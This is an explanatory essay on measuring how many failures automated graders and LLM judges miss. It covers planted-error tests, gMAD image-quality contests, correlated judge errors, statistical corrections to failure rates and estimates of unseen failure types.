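In a planted-error test, a researcher inserts errors into correct outputs and counts how many the grader flags. Because the researcher knows where every error is, they can easily calculate recall for each error type.

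*Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors, of four types and three levels of severity, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The table shows recall for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and for the paper's own program, Skepthical, which combines several language models and always fetches the cited papers.

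| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

On astrophysics, GPT-5.5's overall recall of 61 percent hides the fact that it missed more than four in five citation errors.

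Translation graders can be just as uneven. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that XCOMET and MetricX-24 reliably penalised mistranslated words. But their reference-free versions failed to penalise an obvious error, output written in modern Chinese instead of English.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested a language model that checked a table of data extracted from research documents. The model caught only one of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 entries that the researchers had put in the wrong row or column. It cited page numbers in support of those misplaced entries.

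Recall also depends on how many complaints a grader may make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them but wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 planted errors, GPT-5 identified 39 percent when it could propose ten passages per paper. The two tests also used different models and errors, so the comparison is rough.

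Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so he began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, he removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. If Litvak had planted only inserted mistakes, the combined systems would have had perfect recall.

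Some planted errors may not be real errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted 348 defects in competition programs, but 35 of them may be in code that never runs. A judge that correctly ignores a harmless change appears to have missed a defect. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors by hand for this kind of problem.

A grader can also find an error without reporting it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing program that found 27 percent of planted errors. Some of the errors counted as missed were in its working log but not in its final review.

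A planted-error test can't reveal a failure type its designers didn't think of. FBI, a well-known test suite for LLM judges, has 22 error categories, all designed by people. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used a language model to read each judge's instructions and propose tests for it. For a toxicity judge, the model proposed adding an insult without swear words, which should not lower the toxicity score.

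This method produced 108 distinct kinds of suitable test across five judges, compared with seven from an existing tool with a fixed library. The new tests revealed weaknesses in all five judges, while the existing tool found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. Having a model propose tests can add failure types that the designers hadn't listed, but only those the model proposes. Language models also checked which tests were valid.

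### Letting graders compete

Image researchers can search for a grader's failures without a list of known failure types. Nobody can verify a grader on every possible image, but one counterexample is enough to refute it (*Quantifying Visual Image Quality*, 2021). In a maximum differentiation contest, a program looks for counterexamples by comparing two graders. The original version created new images, which could look very unnatural. The later group version, gMAD, avoids this by searching a fixed collection of images (*Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, 2020).

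One grader is the defender D and the other is the attacker A. From images that the defender scores about equally, the program picks the pair x and y with the largest difference on the attacker:

maximise A(x) − A(y), subject to D(x) ≈ D(y)

People then choose the better image. If they clearly prefer x, the defender was wrong to score the two equally, but if they see hardly any difference, the attacker was wrong to give them different scores. The graders then swap roles, and the program repeats the search at other quality levels. With five graders, three quality levels and one pair per contest, people need to compare only 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 pairs, however large the collection is.

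*Multi-task Feature Enhancement Network for No-Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2024) tests its own grader against an earlier one, VCRNet, by using each to search for pairs of images that the other scored equally but that differ in quality. The pairs VCRNet selected looked almost equally good, so they exposed no clear failure in the new grader. The new grader found pairs that VCRNet had scored equally but that clearly differed in quality. The paper shows examples at two quality levels, which is enough to expose failures but not to estimate how common they are. *SHAMISA* (2026) reports a similar test on a collection without human ratings, and the result also favoured its own grader.

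The people in a gMAD contest don't need a list of defects, so they can discover a new type. Suppose the defender is BRISQUE and the attacker is a neural grader that responds to brightness. BRISQUE gives a photograph and a uniformly brightened copy the same score, the neural grader gives them different scores, and people see that one is too bright. But if the attacker is NIQE, which also doesn't detect uniform brightness shifts, the contest will never select this pair for its difference in brightness.

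*Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild* (2021) used pruned (simplified) copies of a grader as its opponents. Some of the selected image pairs exposed no failures because the grader and its copy both ranked the images as people did. A copy is also likely to make the same mistakes as the original. *I Am Going MAD* (2020), which applies the method to image classifiers, adds that such contests only compare models with each other and can't measure absolute performance.

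### Disagreement and unusual inputs

Sending an expert only the items on which several LLM judges disagree has the same limit, because language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much this matters for a panel of nine. If k judges have errors with an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about as many independent judges as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

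Adding a different kind of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges reviewed 84 cases in which one decision model, a faster and cheaper kind of judge, had been confidently wrong. The LLM judges repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

Another approach is to flag outputs that look unusual, as NIQE does for photographs. This needs no list of failure types, and it can catch a new type if the defect changes the features that the detector measures. But many failures look ordinary. The chatbot's reply about the second floor, for example, resembles replies that correctly admit ignorance. If the detector uses the same features as the grader, both will miss any defect that leaves those features unchanged.

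### Reading a sample

People who read outputs without a checklist can record anything they notice. Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers working this way found 30 recurring problems in the food-ordering agent: nine in the first batch of conversations, seven more in the second and 14 more in the third. The agent had changed by the third batch, and several of the problems were old ones that had returned, but reviewers were still finding new ones.

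The reading time needed to find a failure depends on how rare it is. If a share p of outputs has the failure, a random sample of n outputs contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of including one requires about 3/p outputs. For a failure in one output per thousand, that is 3,000 outputs, or 150 hours of reading at three minutes each. If readers notice the failure only half the time, they need about twice as many outputs.

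Careful readers miss defects. Two people labelled 80 of the agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, with eight conversations flagged by both. Zhang and colleagues attribute seven of the eight disagreements to a real defect that one person had missed.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faulty conversations both readers missed, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. The second reader flagged eight of the first reader's 15 conversations, a recall of about 53 percent. If the second reader's nine flags are 53 percent of all the faulty conversations, there are about 17 in total. Together the two readers flagged 16, which leaves about one that both missed.

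This calculation assumes that every flag is correct and that the two people miss defects independently. If the same defects are hard for both to notice, the true number is higher than the estimate. A defect that neither can notice has no effect on the estimate.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

If a grader's recall is known, a team can use it to correct the failure rate the grader reports. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the grader leaves alone. The grader flags some faulty outputs and some sound ones, so

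flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which was published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a grader flags 4 percent of outputs and has a recall of 0.22 and a specificity of 1, the true failure rate is 0.04/0.22, or about 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that recall for the ordering agent's gate, which caught two of nine problems.

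The estimate is very sensitive to both specificity and recall. If specificity is 0.98 instead of 1, the estimate falls to 0.02/0.20, or 10 percent. At 0.96 it falls to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all the flags. Even with perfect specificity, the gate's confidence interval for recall (6 to 55 percent) allows a true rate anywhere from 7 to more than 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their recall figure is for recurring problems, whereas the formula needs recall for individual outputs.

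The formula fails when the grader flags nothing. The numerator is then specificity − 1, so for any grader that is better than chance, the estimate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, regardless of recall. But reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch where the gate had flagged no conversations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flagged rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right if recall is unknown, because recall could be zero, and the grader would then flag nothing whatever the true rate was. If recall were known to be 0.22, though, zero flags in 100 conversations would be informative, because the chance of that result would be only about 5 percent if 13 percent of conversations were faulty.

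Even an accurate recall figure may describe only the listed failure types. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 outputs have listed defects and another 40 have an unlisted one. The grader catches 80 percent of the listed defects, none of the unlisted ones, and raises no false alarms. A planted-error test correctly measures its recall on the listed types as 0.80. The grader flags 48 outputs, so the formula gives an estimated fault rate of 0.048/0.80 = 6 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. Planting more errors of the listed types would make the 0.80 more precise but wouldn't reveal the 40 outputs with the unlisted defect.

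Litvak considered a similar correction for scientific papers. If systems catch only 10 percent of one type of error, a researcher could assume that papers contain ten times as many of those errors as the systems find. He notes that this correction fails for types of error that no system can catch.

### Bounds on a judge's errors

When people check a random sample of outputs, recall measured on that sample accounts for unlisted defects as long as the checkers notice them. Such samples are usually small, so the estimates are noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the noise. People and a judge label the same small sample, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The method then looks for the failure rate and the judge's recall and false positive rate that make all these labels most probable, while keeping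 the judge's two rates within limits set by the small sample.

For example, suppose people find 20 failures in the small sample and the judge flagged 12 of them. If every value of recall was equally plausible beforehand, recall now follows a Beta(13, 9) distribution. The method restricts its estimate of recall to the range that contains 75 percent of this distribution, about 0.47 to 0.71. More human labels narrow this range.

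The researchers tested this mainly on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. The mean squared error of the estimated failure rate was up to about 9 percent lower than with existing methods, and up to about 30 percent lower when they grouped items by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by at most about 5 and 16 percent, respectively. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

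If the limits exclude the true values, the estimate is biased, and adding more judge labels won't remove the bias. In the analysis by Shen and colleagues, when failures are rare, an error in the false positive rate matters more than an equal error in recall. At a failure rate of 5 percent, it matters 19 times as much. The method also can't compensate for failures missing from the human sample. A defect that occurs in one output per thousand has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200.

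### Estimating how many types remain unseen

The number of failure types found only once can indicate how many are still missing. Suppose reviewers collect 200 defects and sort them into 30 types, of which 12 have one example and six have two. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good–Turing estimate as the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once. Here that share is 12/200, so the next defect has about a 6 percent chance of being a new type. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of types as 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42, which leaves 12 unseen.

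Both estimates depend on how finely people divide the types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped items that language models produced, such as rubric items, by shared words and then applied these statistics. With a strict standard of similarity, nearly every item was its own type and the chance of finding a new one stayed close to 1. With a looser standard, the estimated total from the same data was about 191 types for one benchmark and 550 for another. A team that counts a wrong price for a latte and a wrong price for a flat white as separate failure types may never seem to run out of new ones.

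These estimates also depend on who or what detects the defects. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that if every failure is labelled correctly, the probability of encountering one not seen before falls towards zero as testing continues. The result extends to an imperfect labeller, provided there is no failure it will always miss. A grader that measures only sound quality would never count wrong words as a failure, so the estimated chance of finding a new type could approach zero while the recordings were still full of them. The test inputs also have to resemble those from real users, who may start asking for something new.

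### Checks that bypass the grader

A team can check some properties directly instead of relying on a grader's opinion. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed papers with the same instructions as a single call and as an agent that could run code. On astrophysics papers, running code raised recall from 79 to 91 percent for numerical errors and from 55 to 71 percent for mathematical errors. On machine learning papers, which had less to calculate, recall didn't change significantly for either type of error.

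Running a program tests it only on the inputs that somebody tries. One defect planted in the competition programs stored a number in a format too small for large values, so a test with only small numbers would miss it. A calculation can also be done correctly but for the wrong question.

Looking up a record helps when the grader doesn't already know the answer. Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers, caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. The agent could also have fetched the papers but never did, so it seems better to make the lookup compulsory. Fetching papers gave Skepthical no clear advantage on machine learning, where the models apparently knew the literature better. The record itself may also be incomplete or out of date, as with the internet standards described earlier.

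For an agent that takes orders or bookings, a program can check whether the database is in the correct state after the conversation. This can catch a wrong order even if nobody had listed its cause. But someone has to specify the correct final state, which is a kind of reference answer, and the check doesn't show where the conversation went wrong. It also misses harmful statements that don't affect the order, such as a false claim that a drink contains no nuts.

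For synthetic speech, a speech recogniser can transcribe the audio, and a program can compare the transcript with the text the system was supposed to read. This can catch "fifty" in place of "fifteen", which a sound-quality grader like DNSMOS would probably miss. The comparison doesn't detect a wrong voice or an inappropriate tone, and it may miss a garbled word because a good recogniser may transcribe it as the right one. An enhanced telephone call has no script, so the program can only compare transcripts of the noisy and enhanced recordings, which doesn't help where noise covered the word.
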